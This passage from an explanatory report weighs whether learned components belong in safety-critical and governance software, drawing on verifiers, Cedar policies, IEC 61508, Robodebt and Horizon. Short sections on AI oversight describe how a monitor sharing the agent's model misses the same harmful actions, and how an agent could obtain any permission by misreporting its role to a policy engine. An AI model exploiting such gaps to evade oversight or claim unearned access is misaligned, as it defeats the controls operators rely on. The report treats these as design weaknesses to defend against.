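The two 1993 papers are about ordinary programs, not machine learning, but their formulas apply equally to a program that somebody wrote and one that an algorithm fitted to data. If testing can't show that a neural network meets 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, it can't show that for hand-written flight software either, and passengers fly with that software every day. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, likewise finds that prior testing can't demonstrate the reliability that avionics require. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*,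 IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validation at SIL 4 but acknowledges that very high reliability is extremely hard to demonstrate this way.

The usual reply is that developers of conventional software have other evidence, from tracing, code review and strict procedures. This is true, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence was worth as much as its users believed. Suppose a development method has produced software of the required reliability in all of n projects. For an observer with no prior opinion, the probability that the next project will succeed is

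(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes, the estimated chance that the next product meets its target is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that it misses. They also considered this estimate optimistic, because projects differ and developers seldom know whether past products met such targets.

The comparison is therefore closer than supporters of exclusion sometimes suggest. Conventional methods provide some evidence that learned components lack, but nobody seems to know how much gathering it lowers the failure rate. The evidence is most convincing for small programs. Four engineers can read the shutdown controller in a day and agree on what it does, but they can't do this for a million lines of hand-written code. A program that size doesn't obviously deserve more trust than a small network with few inputs. An engineer who accepts the argument against the network should also object to needlessly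 complicated ordinary software in the controller.

### What a neural-network verifier proves

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that a network's output satisfies a condition for every input in a given range. Here is a toy version of the supplier's network, with pressure p in bar and temperature t on a scale from 0 to 1:

h₁ = max(0, p − t)

h₂ = max(0, p + t − 2)

s = h₁ + h₂ − 2.5

The network closes the valve if s is above 0. The engineers want proof that it closes the valve at every pressure from 2.6 to 4 bar and every temperature on the scale.

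The verifier first calculates that in this range h₁ is at least 1.6 and h₂ at least 0.6, so s is at least −0.3. This bound is too loose to settle the question, because it combines the value of h₁ at the highest temperature with the value of h₂ at the lowest. The verifier then splits the temperature range in two. From 0 to 0.5, h₁ is at least 2.1 and h₂ at least 0.6. From 0.5 to 1, h₁ is at least 1.6 and h₂ at least 1.1. In both halves s is at least 0.2, so the network always closes the valve in this range.

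The proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no test could do, but it establishes only the property the engineers specified. This network also closes the valve at 2.3 bar, where s is 0.1 at every temperature, which would cause needless shutdowns. The engineers would have to think of a requirement to avoid such shutdowns and check it separately.

Real verifiers use tighter bounds and may have to split the problem into a very large number of pieces. An annual competition compares them. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe its rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid *counterexample*, an input that violates the property. It gets nothing if it runs out of time and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. In 2025, eight teams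 submitted tools and one withdrew. There were 25 sets of tasks, each limited to six hours of computing.

The networks varied greatly in size. One set used the ACAS Xu networks, which approximate the collision-avoidance table for drones and have only a few hundred neurons each. Another used VGG-16, an image classifier with more than 100 million weights. Several tools attempted both of these sets, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, attempted all the sets.

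The size of a network is a poor measure of how much a proof about it establishes, though. A typical proof for an image classifier shows only that changing each pixel of one particular picture by no more than a small amount does not change the answer. For ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, a proof can cover a large part of all possible encounters. This explains how researchers can run verification tools on VGG-16 while the National Academies still conclude that the methods do not scale to large, deep networks and that the attacks they cover are highly restricted.

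Cameras pose a more basic difficulty. A verifier needs the property in mathematical form, and the National Academies see no clear way to specify that an image contains a car. Verifiers are most useful where people can write down what the network must do. People can do this for the plant, but the requirement they write is nearly the same as the rule that the network would replace.

Verifiers can also make mistakes, so the competition penalises wrong answers. For some tasks in 2025, the outputs tools reported with their counterexamples differed from those ONNX Runtime computed for the same inputs, and the organisers relied on the runtime's outputs. Engineers would have to make sure that a proof applies to the network as it runs on the controller. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same concern about proofs of ordinary programs, because a proof applies to a formal description of a product and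 its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

### Can engineers verify a learned subsystem as a whole?

One proposal is to divide the subsystem and apply existing standards to as much of it as possible. Ladkin quotes ISO/IEC TR 5469, which describes many AI systems as consisting of a model that holds information and an algorithm that uses it. The algorithm is ordinary software, so developers can often handle it under IEC 61508. In the supplier's network, the algorithm would be the inference runtime and the model would be the weights.

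Ladkin objects that this picture does not fit some of the earliest safety-related uses of neural networks. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a network that was meant to let the pilot keep normal control after the loss of a control surface. In such a system, the learned component is part of the controller and may keep adjusting itself in flight. It sends commands to the aircraft, so a wrong command makes the aircraft do the wrong thing. Developers who had checked only the ordinary software around it would have left the most dangerous part unchecked.

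He calls it an open question how engineers can verify and validate machine-learning subsystems, and he accepts that the division suits some other kinds of AI. His objection that a controller issues commands while the algorithm in the report makes predictions is weaker than the rest, because prediction is only the report's example of an output. But his main point applies to the plant too. Even a perfect runtime would execute whatever the weights determine, so approving the runtime does not show that the valve will close.

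Ladkin proposes judging a model by whether its domain is precise, its answers are accurate, and it can justify them with a chain of reasoning. A controller would have to be accurate for all inputs in its operating range. He leaves open how to calculate risk from these criteria, as a safety integrity level (SIL) would require.

Braband and Schäbe attempt such a calculation by treating a classifier's mistakes like random hardware failures. In their example, a SIL 1 function may fail on one demand in ten, and they allot half of that failure rate to the classifier. They divide the classifier's share between its known error rate and the uncertainty about that rate. The method works because they assume the data follow a known bell-shaped distribution. Nobody knows the distribution of realistic data. They leave it as a research challenge to build a safety argument for a classifier that only has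 to separate points on a plane.

The National Academies conclude that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards. The components depend on statistical assumptions that give little weight to rare events, and they can't guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. The committee does not recommend a permanent ban. It wants developers to divide the operating conditions into scenarios, set an accuracy target for each and collect enough data to meet it, with a separate team gathering the test data. It also wants components to report how uncertain they are and detect unfamiliar inputs. All this would require changes in research, training and engineering practice, and the committee explicitly does not ask the public to trust such systems broadly.

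### Functions that nobody can write as rules

The argument is weaker where there is no conventional alternative. Nobody has written rules that reliably recognise a pedestrian in a camera image in all kinds of clothing, weather and light. CENELEC sees the value of machine learning in such applications, where people can't fully specify the requirements in logical form. An engineer who excludes learned components there must either give up the function or leave it to a person.

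Designers can often change the function instead. A factory does not need to recognise people near a dangerous machine if a light curtain stops the machine whenever anything breaks the beam. But a car on a public road can't stop for everything. In 2018 an experimental Uber vehicle killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin recounts that the system had sensed her but kept changing its classification of her during the last five seconds, and braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. A rule to brake for any obstacle in the path would not have depended on the classification, but it would also have caused unnecessary braking.

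Braband and Schäbe think AI can be used without an extensive safety assessment of the AI itself if its failures have no critical consequences, or if a simpler conventional system checks its dangerous decisions and can block them. The second option works only if somebody can write the check. They also think an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a person can always override it. This seems optimistic, given the fatal crashes Ladkin describes in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise an obstacle and the driver did not react.

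A learned component may also be safer than what it replaces. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where people are known to fail fairly often and a moderately dependable robot could often reduce the risk. Testing is useful again in such cases because the required reliability is much lower. If people miss one dangerous situation in 100, about 300 representative situations without a miss would show, at 95% confidence, that the component does better. Rejecting it for not being shown to meet a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would then keep a less safe system in use.

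The supplier can't use this defence against the 2.6 bar rule. The rule only compares two numbers, and if it does that correctly, there are almost no failures left for the network to remove. Most of the remaining risk comes from the sensors and the valve, which the network would also use.

### Where the argument holds

| Kind of function | Does the argument hold? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a valve at a known limit | Yes | A short rule does the job and engineers can check it |
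| Continuous control with a very low permitted failure rate | Yes, for most networks | Testing takes too long and verifiers cover only some properties |
| Rarely needed function with a realistic simulator | Partly | A few hundred or thousand tests can be enough if they are representative |
| Small network that copies an approved table | Partly | Engineers can compare it with the table and prove some properties |
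| Recognising people or objects on a public road | Not as a reason for a complete ban | There may be no rule to use instead, but the evidence is still weak |
| Replacing a method that often fails | No, if representative tests show an improvement | Exclusion would keep the more dangerous method |
| Work that cannot affect safety | No | A failure has no dangerous consequence |

The case against the supplier's network would be weaker if the simulator had a proven record and there were far more real pressure rises to compare it with, but that would not give the plant a reason to use the network. The few seconds the network saves would matter only if the present valve closed too late, and in that case the engineers could lower the limit to 2.5 bar instead.

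The file-type model in the operator display belongs in the last row only while no operator relies on a converted procedure to decide whether to shut down. If operators do rely on one, the engineers could convert the procedures in advance, have someone check the text, and install the display without the converter.

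## The case for keeping learned components out of governance software

The limit of 2.6 bar protects the vessel only as long as nobody raises it carelessly. The plant therefore needs governance software, which determines who may change the limit, blocks everyone else and records each change. Banks, public agencies and software companies also depend on governance software, usually where there is no physical danger.

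| Kind | What it does | What someone may ask afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Lets a person or program read or change something | Why did it refuse me? |
| Policy engine | Compares requests with written rules for other programs | Which rule applied? |
| Release gate | Blocks a new software version until it passes set checks | How did this version get through? |
| Audit log | Records who did what, and when | Is the record complete and unaltered? |
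| Vote counting | Turns ballots into totals | Would a second count agree? |
| Shutdown command | Lets an authorised person stop a system | Why did the system keep running? |

Engineers judge a safety function, such as closing a valve, mainly by how often it fails. That isn't enough for a governance decision, because a low error rate doesn't help a person whom the software wrongly refused. The decision must also be reproducible, explainable and open to appeal, so that someone can repeat it and get the same result, tell that person the reason, and reverse it if it was wrong.

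Some software has to meet both governance and safety requirements. A program that lets an unauthorized person raise the pressure limit to 5 bar has disabled the safety function, so the safety arguments also apply to it.

### Microsoft's decision record 0004

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checks an AI agent's actions before they are carried out. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as deleting a file, and carries them out through other software. *ADR 0004*, a short design record dated 26 March 2026, documents the developers' decision to use written rules instead of language models to allow or deny each action. The rules are written either in simple configuration files or in a policy language such as Rego or Cedar.

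The developers give three reasons for keeping learned components out. Rules take less than a millisecond to evaluate, while guards built on language models add tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The models also behave probabilistically, which makes them hard to test and audit. And a decision that has to be safe under failure can't depend on "model mood, prompt quality, or external inference availability". The developers admit that any nuanced judgement about open text therefore has to happen elsewhere, for example when people draft the policies or review what a policy would have blocked in a trial run.

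The speed argument is convincing for agents. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, a 100-millisecond check on each adds 100 seconds, while a 10-microsecond check adds 0.01 seconds. The difference doesn't matter to an engineer who changes a pressure limit twice a year. The other two reasons apply more to large models on remote servers than to small ones on the same computer.

A policy engine without learned components can still apply rules to values that a model has computed, such as the risk score in "refuse if the risk score is above 80". The engine evaluates this rule the same way every time, but if a neural network produces the score, the network's weights determine whom the software refuses. By the definition used here, the program then has a learned component. A team that wants to exclude learned components therefore has to check both the policy engine and the data that goes into its rules.

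### A Cedar policy evaluated step by step

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Rego is an older alternative that builds on the database language Datalog. As Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, explain, each Cedar policy has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope that limits which people, actions and objects it covers, and optional conditions. The plant could write two policies, with pressures in millibars:

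```
// Team rule
permit(
  principal in Team::"process-engineers",
  action == Action::"ChangeLimit",
  resource == Controller::"vessel-1"
);

// Ceiling rule
forbid(
  principal,
  action == Action::"ChangeLimit",
  resource == Controller::"vessel-1"
)
when { context.newLimit > 2600 };
```

Suppose Maria, a process engineer, asks to lower the limit to 2,500. For the team rule, the engine checks that she belongs to the team, the action is a change of limit and the object is this controller. All three are true, so the request satisfies the rule. For the ceiling rule, the action and the controller match, but 2,500 is not above 2,600, so the request doesn't satisfy it. The engine allows a request that satisfies at least one permit policy and no forbid policy, so Maria may make the change.

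| Request | Team rule | Ceiling rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, 2,500 | satisfied | not satisfied | allow |
| Maria, 3,000 | satisfied | satisfied | deny |
| Tom, an operator, 2,500 | not satisfied | not satisfied | deny |
| Maria, 3,000, but the display misspells `newLimit` | satisfied | error | allow |

The engine also returns the policies that determined the result. When it refuses Maria's 3,000, it returns the ceiling rule, and she can ask the rule's author why the ceiling is there. For Tom it returns no policies, because none permitted his request.

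In the last row of the table, the display's code misspells `newLimit`, so the engine can't find it and reports an error. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error. Here that policy is the ceiling, so a single misspelling lets the request through.

Cedar's *validator* checks policies against a *schema*, a description of the data, and rules out such errors if the requests also conform to the schema. The engineers could instead drop the ceiling rule and add "when the new limit is at most 2,600" to the team rule. The same misspelling would then lead to a refusal, because the engine would ignore the only policy that permits the change. The version with a separate ceiling rule is dangerous, although both versions are short, readable and free of machine learning.

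### What the proofs about Cedar cover

Disselkoen and colleagues list seven properties that Cedar's developers have proved:

1. If a request satisfies any forbid policy, the engine denies it.
2. If a request satisfies no permit policy, the engine denies it.
3. If the engine allows a request, the request satisfied some permit policy.
4. The order of the policies makes no difference.
5. The engine can skip the policies it considers irrelevant without changing the decision.
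6. A policy that passes the validator never causes a type error, such as comparing a name with a number.
7. Every evaluation comes to an end.

These proofs are about a 1,673-line model of Cedar written in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. The engine that customers run is a separate 15,693-line Rust program. To check that the two agree, the developers generate millions of random policies and requests and compare the answers, running each test target for six hours a day. Trying to prove the properties revealed four bugs, and testing revealed 21 more. Eight of the 21 came from tests of the code that reads and formats policies, which has no Lean model.

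One of the policy engine's 21 bugs was in a third-party package for parsing IP addresses, which the developers eventually replaced with their own. The engine had been carefully checked, and the faulty dependency involved no machine learning.

*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) describes four security holes in commercial and open-source firewalls, none of which came from a badly written policy. In one, two parts of a Palo Alto Networks product read the same web address differently, so an attacker could get past the login. To avoid such errors, the paper's method generates the enforcement code directly from a specification and includes a proof that the code accepts exactly the requests the policy allows. This requires a very limited language, with eight rules in the paper's implementation and no wildcards in addresses. The paper states that the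 proof covers the enforcement of a policy, not whether the policy is secure.

Engineers can check a policy's content too, if they can state what it should guarantee. For the plant, the guarantee could be that nobody can raise the limit above 2,600. An analysis tool translates the policies into a logical formula, and a solver searches for a request that breaks the guarantee. If none exists, the guarantee holds for every request that conforms to the schema. AWS explains that if the tool reports a violation, there is at least one real case of it. Neural-network verifiers attempt similar proofs, but Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough to make such questions decidable.

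*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves five analyses of this kind correct, though the solver must still be trusted. A demonstration tool built on Torlak's models took less than 60 milliseconds per question and found possible mistakes in three of eight sets of example policies, which suggests that people often get even short rules wrong.

Language models can help write the rules without taking part in the decisions. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system in which a model turns plain-language instructions into Cedar policies, which then control agents at run time. *AutoCedar* (2026) adds a verifier to guide the writing. Once someone has approved the policies, the engine evaluates them without the model. This fits Microsoft's decision, but someone has to check the policies the model drafts. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), which introduces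 proofs for another policy language, warns that an agent may fit a policy too closely to the existing tests, and recommends combining tests with proofs.

### The French decision on self-revising algorithms

In 2018 the French parliament extended the circumstances in which a public agency may refuse someone a benefit without an official looking at the case. A group of senators objected that some algorithms learn and can revise their own rules, so the agency would not know which rules it had applied. The Conseil constitutionnel (2018), France's constitutional court, upheld the law in decision 2018-765 DC but set limits on its use.

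An agency may base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm only under three conditions:

1. The decision must say that an algorithm produced it, and the agency must explain the algorithm's main features on request. If it can't do so without revealing a protected secret, it can't use the algorithm as the sole basis.
2. The person must be able to appeal to the agency, which can't rely on the algorithm alone when it reconsiders the case. A court can review the decision too.
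3. The algorithm must not process sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

The court then held that the agency must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in their case. Learning algorithms that can revise the rules they apply "without the control and validation" of the agency therefore can't be the sole basis of a decision.

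The rule about self-revision is narrower than a ban on machine learning. It clearly excludes a model that keeps updating its weights in service without anyone checking the changes. It doesn't exclude a model that is retrained every month if the agency validates each version before use, and it doesn't apply to a model that only advises an official. A model with fixed weights doesn't revise itself, but the agency would still have to explain in detail how the model reached its result, which may be a more serious obstacle. The agency could explain a Cedar policy's result by showing the person the rule, but it is unclear what would count as an intelligible explanation for a neural network with thousands of weights.

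The words "sole basis" are also open to dispute. The French family-benefits agency gives each recipient a risk score to choose whom to investigate. According to SAF's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), a statement by the scheme's opponents, 15 organisations challenged the score before France's highest administrative court, and ten more joined them in January. Because the score selects people for a check and doesn't itself end a payment, the agency could argue that it isn't the sole basis of any decision. Even so, according to Vie publique, the transparency duties in a 2016 law apply whether an algorithm makes an individual decision or only helps an official make it.

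### Reproducibility, independence and availability

The case for excluding learned components is weaker if they can meet the same requirements as written rules. Three of the usual premises for exclusion need checking.

A network with fixed weights can meet the reproducibility requirement, as it can in a safety function. The reproducibility argument is strongest against a remote language model that picks its words partly at random and that the provider can replace overnight. Rule-based decisions aren't automatically reproducible either. Cutler and colleagues guarantee that Cedar gives the same decision for the same request, policies and data about people and objects. If Maria's access depends on being in the engineering team and she leaves it on Friday, repeating her Thursday request with Friday's data gives a refusal. The audit log therefore has to keep the request, the policies and the data.

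Getting the same result twice also doesn't explain it. If a network refuses Maria every time, she knows no more than she did after the first refusal. But people can sometimes check a result without understanding the software. If a learned component reads the marks on paper ballots, officials can count the ballots by hand, so the component is much less worrying than it would be in an election without paper.

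**Independence from the system being governed.** In an invented example, an agent attempts a harmful action once in 1,000 tasks, and a monitor misses one harmful action in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, a harmful action gets through once in 100,000 tasks. If the monitor runs on the same model and misreads every situation that the agent misreads, one gets through in every 1,000, the same rate as with no monitor. The real rate probably lies between these, and a team would have to measure the overlap for its own models. Microsoft's developers don't use this argument in their decision record, but it seems at least as good as the one about speed.

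The argument is about shared models, so it doesn't exclude a monitor that other people trained on other data. A policy engine also isn't independent just because it uses rules. In another case that Iammongkol and colleagues describe, a Palo Alto Networks firewall gave people administrator access because it trusted a field that an attacker could fill in. Similarly, an agent that reports its own role to the policy engine can get any permission by claiming a role that has it. The engine needs to get such facts from a source that the agent can't change.

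If access control depends on a model on a remote server, it stops working when the connection fails. This is an argument against remote services rather than learned components, because a model on the plant's own computer avoids the problem and a remote policy engine has it too.

A team also has to decide what the software should do during a failure. Refusing every request is usually safe for access control, but refusing a shutdown command would leave the operator unable to stop the plant. Shutdown is therefore the clearest case for excluding learned components. The software only has to establish that an authorised person gave the command, and any other component in the path, learned or not, could block it.

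### What rules cannot judge

Suppose the plant requires a written reason for every change to the limit. A Cedar policy can check that the reason isn't empty, or that it contains the word "maintenance", but not whether it makes sense, so Maria could write "maintenance" every time. Similarly, a release gate can confirm that two people approved a change, but not that its description is honest.

Microsoft's developers admitted this drawback, and it is larger for AI agents because much of what they do consists of text. AI developers therefore use learned monitors as an extra layer.

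Such a monitor does the least damage if it can only hold requests for a person to review and can't permit anything the rules forbid. Its misses then leave the plant no worse off than with rules alone, as long as people don't relax the rules or their own reviews because the monitor is there. False alarms remain a problem. If 2,000 legitimate requests arrive each month and the monitor wrongly holds 1% of them, someone has to be available to release 20 requests a month promptly. The monitor should not be able to hold a shutdown command.

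### Horizon and Robodebt

Horizon, one of the worst failures of governance software, had no learned components. It was the accounting system in British post offices, and the Post Office treated its figures as evidence that the people running the branches had lost or stolen money. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, about 1,000 of them were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015 because of the defective software. The public inquiry found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that there was a real possibility 13 had killed themselves.

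People wrote Horizon's rules, so in principle they could have examined the code and found the errors. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, was satisfied that a number of employees knew, or should have known, that the early version could make errors, according to a passage from the inquiry's first volume quoted by The Post Office Project. The Post Office kept maintaining that the system was accurate. The rest of the final report was still to come when Williams gave his update in July (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

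Robodebt, an Australian scheme, is harder to reconcile with the case for exclusion. It compared people's benefits with their tax records and demanded repayment where the two seemed to disagree. Its central rule, which spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, was simple enough to apply by hand.

Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then stops working and claims a benefit for the other half. Averaging spreads her $13,000 income over the whole year, so she is treated as earning $500 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100, she appears to have been overpaid $200 in each of those 13 fortnights and gets a bill for $2,600 that she does not owe. (The amounts and the benefit formula are invented.) In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*,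 published in The Conversation, the Royal Commission's expert points out that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings over a tax year.

Australia's robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Its income-averaging rule was reproducible and easy to explain. People could appeal, and some won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. The Royal Commission blamed the automation itself, citing "removing the human element" as a key factor in the harm, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

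Excluding learned components is therefore not enough to make governance software fair or even lawful. But because the rule was readable, lawyers could compare it with the Social Security Act and show that it was wrong for everyone.

According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the government decided in 2020 to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. If a neural network had set the debts, its errors would probably have differed from person to person, and each case might have needed a separate argument.

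Written rules make mistakes easier to find and to correct for everyone at once, but only if somebody looks for the mistakes and has the power to fix them. At the plant, Maria needs to be able to appeal a refusal to someone who can change the rule and is open to finding that it is wrong.

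## What safety standards and laws forbid, discourage and allow

The supplier's network is a poor choice for the shutdown controller, but whether the plant may install it depends on technical standards and laws. Companies follow a standard such as IEC 61508 because a law, a regulator or a customer's contract refers to it. The EU also cites some standards in its Official Journal, and a product that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A company may meet those requirements in another way, but then it has to produce the evidence itself.

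Safety standards and laws rarely ban learned components outright, but some functional-safety standards explicitly forbid AI, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the technical report usually known as TR 5469. More often, the rules become stricter as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises or as a component gets closer to the safety function.

### The entry in IEC 61508-3:2010

Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, has an annex that grades techniques at each SIL. The table for software architecture (how a program is divided into parts and how those parts handle faults) includes "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The standard makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and grades it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

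A developer who uses such a technique anyway has to explain why during safety planning and get the agreement of the assessor, the person or organisation that independently judges whether a safety function meets the standard. The explanation has to refer to another annex, which lists properties that a design should have, such as simplicity, predictable behaviour and ease of verification and testing. The vessel's function is SIL 2, so if the row applies to the supplier's network, the supplier must argue that the network has these properties or that something else makes up for their absence. Developers also have to justify leaving out a "highly recommended" technique, so both grades are strong defaults.

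Engineers disagree about whether the row applies to the network. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, interprets the row as covering AI in general, including deep learning, and gives complexity as one of the main objections. Lundteigen also interprets it broadly.

The text supports a narrower reading. The row's name limits it to fault correction, and the description in Part 7 of the standard covers systems that help to predict faults, correct them and support maintenance. Such a program might detect that one of two pressure sensors has failed and find a way to continue with the other. Part 7 also suggests that developers can derive the program's rules directly from the specification and check them against it. That sounds like the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s, which are nearly the opposite of learned components.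 The supplier's network doesn't correct faults, and nobody derived its weights from a specification.

The table contains no rule against using AI to close the valve. Supporters of the broad reading can argue that a committee that distrusted AI to correct faults probably wouldn't have trusted it to close the valve either, and they may be right about the committee.

The dispute has limited practical effect, because a technique without its own row still has to meet the rest of Part 3. Part 3 recommends tracing requirements to the architecture at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommends it at SIL 3 and 4, but nobody can trace requirements to individual weights. On the narrow reading, the supplier doesn't have to justify using AI as such, but still has to justify each departure from the ordinary requirements and convince an assessor.

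Developers face a similar problem when a standard doesn't mention AI. Analog Devices found nothing about AI in ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, and concluded that the guidance in IEC 61508 would apply in theory. Carmakers already seemed to be using AI widely then. ISO has since published a separate document on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800.

### Technology classes and usage levels

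TR 5469 classifies AI in two ways. The *technology class*, from I to III, depends on whether existing methods can show that the technology is safe enough. The *usage level*, from A1 to D, depends on how directly the technology can affect the safety function. The document is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements.

A technology is in class I if developers can build and review it under existing functional-safety standards. An example would be a decision tree for the vessel that has five conditions, each of which an engineer can compare with the hazard analysis. A technology is in class II if existing standards don't fully cover it but developers can identify other methods that give enough assurance. The toy network with two inputs might qualify, because a verifier can prove that it closes the valve at every pressure from 2.6 to 4 bar. A technology is in class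 III if nobody can yet identify methods that give enough assurance. A large language model that reads the operators' notes and decides whether to close the valve would probably be in this class.

These classes don't match the definition of a learned component. The decision tree isn't a learned component if each condition traces to a requirement, even if an algorithm chose the conditions. Most learned components in safety functions would be in class II or III, and the boundary between those two is hard to draw. ISO and IEC expect developers to decide case by case which properties a system needs, so the class depends on the application as well as the technology. The class can also change when better methods appear.

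The report's introduction suggests that one way to judge a difficult case is to ask whether a known scientific relationship connects the inputs with the output. If so, a model can be transparent and reasonably complete, and developers can show that it is compatible with the safety requirements. Compatibility is hard to show when the phenomenon is too complex for such an explanation. This test favours a model of pressure in a vessel over a model of what a pedestrian looks like.

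The usage levels are easier to apply. The examples in the table are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Example at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, for a function that can make automated decisions | The supplier's network closes the valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, for a function that can't make automated decisions | A network warns technicians that a pressure sensor is drifting |
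| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | An AI assistant writes part of the shutdown logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't make automated decisions | An AI assistant writes the code for the drift warning |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A learned process controller changes how often the pressure gets too high |
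| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | The file-type model runs on a separate computer, and no operator relies on its results for safety |

The level for a diagnostic network isn't always clear. ISO/IEC point out that the evaluation can change if the diagnosis is critical to safety rather than one minor contribution among many. If technicians stopped testing the sensors by hand because the network monitors them, its warnings would matter much more than you'd expect from the label A2.

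Level C is easy to overlook. If the pressure now reaches the limit once every ten years and the valve fails once in 150 demands, the valve can be expected to fail when needed about once in 1,500 years. A learned process controller that saves energy but lets the pressure reach the limit every two years would increase that to about once in 300 years, even though the shutdown system is unchanged.

The plant could also move the supplier's network from level A1 to level C without changing its weights. The 2.6 bar rule would stay in the controller as the safety function, and the network could only close the valve earlier. ISO/IEC place AI at level C if it clearly provides additional risk reduction and its failure isn't critical. The engineers would have to make sure that the network can't delay or block the rule. False alarms from the network would still shut the plant down unnecessarily, but the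 SIL 2 claim would no longer depend on the network.

Class and level together determine what developers have to do. Level D needs no requirements specific to AI, as long as the separation works. At the other levels, class I technology can follow existing standards, while class II needs suitable additional requirements. For class III, ISO/IEC knew of no sufficient set of methods in 2024. Their suggestions for controlling AI include a supervising function that keeps its output within safe limits, a mechanism that switches to another system when it detects a problem, and several different models that do the same job.

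### The third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts the three classes under the name *software technology classes*. IEC circulated the draft of Part 3 for a vote on 21 February 2025, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) published the scope of several parts for comment. In BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the draft scope of Part 1 covers class I algorithms, and class II algorithms in combination with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that builds on TR 5469. It gives no route for class III.

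A manufacturer could still build a class III safety function without a route to conformity, but it couldn't claim that the function conforms to IEC 61508. If a regulator or customer insists on conformity, the lack of a route has the same effect as a ban, because the manufacturer can't make the sale.

But the draft was inconsistent. In the scope of Part 3, as BSI reproduced it, classes II and III follow class I in a sentence with no verb, so a reader could take class III to be included or excluded. This looks like an editing mistake, but software developers use Part 3 more than any other part.

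A note in the scope of Part 1 allows engineers to apply the concept of a SIL to the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class, including class III. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a processor as suitable for SIL 3 and sell it with a large neural network installed. This could mislead a buyer, because the claim would cover only the processor's own failures, not whether the network closes the valve at the right time.

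The third edition is not yet published. IEC registered the final text of Part 3 for approval on 1 June 2026, and the vote closes in November. The revision keeps all three classes, since IEC's summary of the final Part 4 lists their definitions. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), IEC's summary of Part 1, describes the change concerning AI as a "clarification" of the scope with references to external guidance. Neither summary gives the final wording on class III, so the 2025 position may have changed. Until the new edition comes out, developers have to work with the 2010 edition and its row on fault correction.

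TS 22440 doesn't seem to be finished either. ISO/IEC list Part 3, which contains examples, as a committee draft whose comment period ended on 11 April 2026. Part 1 contains requirements to be used with existing functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. The requirements cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI used to help develop safety functions. BSI says the working group includes experts from the international committees on AI and on functional safety.

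If IEC 61508 appears in early 2027, as the 61508 Association expects, and TS 22440 takes longer, developers of class II components will have a standard that depends on requirements that are still in draft. A cautious assessor might refuse to accept the draft.

### EN 50716 for railways

EN 50716 lists "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in Table A.3, which covers software architecture. For basic integrity, the level below SIL 1, it gives no recommendation for or against. Its predecessor, EN 50128, graded AI fault correction as "not recommended" from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and EN 50716 appears to have kept that grade for the broader entry. IEC 61508 is less strict at SIL 1, where it is neutral.

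CENELEC's draft amendment of April 2026 does not change the grades. The committee considered it too early to relax them, because there are no mature and widely accepted standards for verifying machine learning in railways. It wanted to correct misunderstandings about which software Table A.3 covers. According to *Railway Applications*, the techniques in the table are for the architecture of run-time functions, and the table does not apply directly to support tools or to the production of application data or source code.

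Application data is the information that adapts a general program to one place, such as the track layout for a signalling system. A developer would have only a weak argument that a model's weights are also data and therefore exempt from the table. The weights determine what the run-time function does, and the draft's discussion of machine learning in the architecture deals with training data and trained software.

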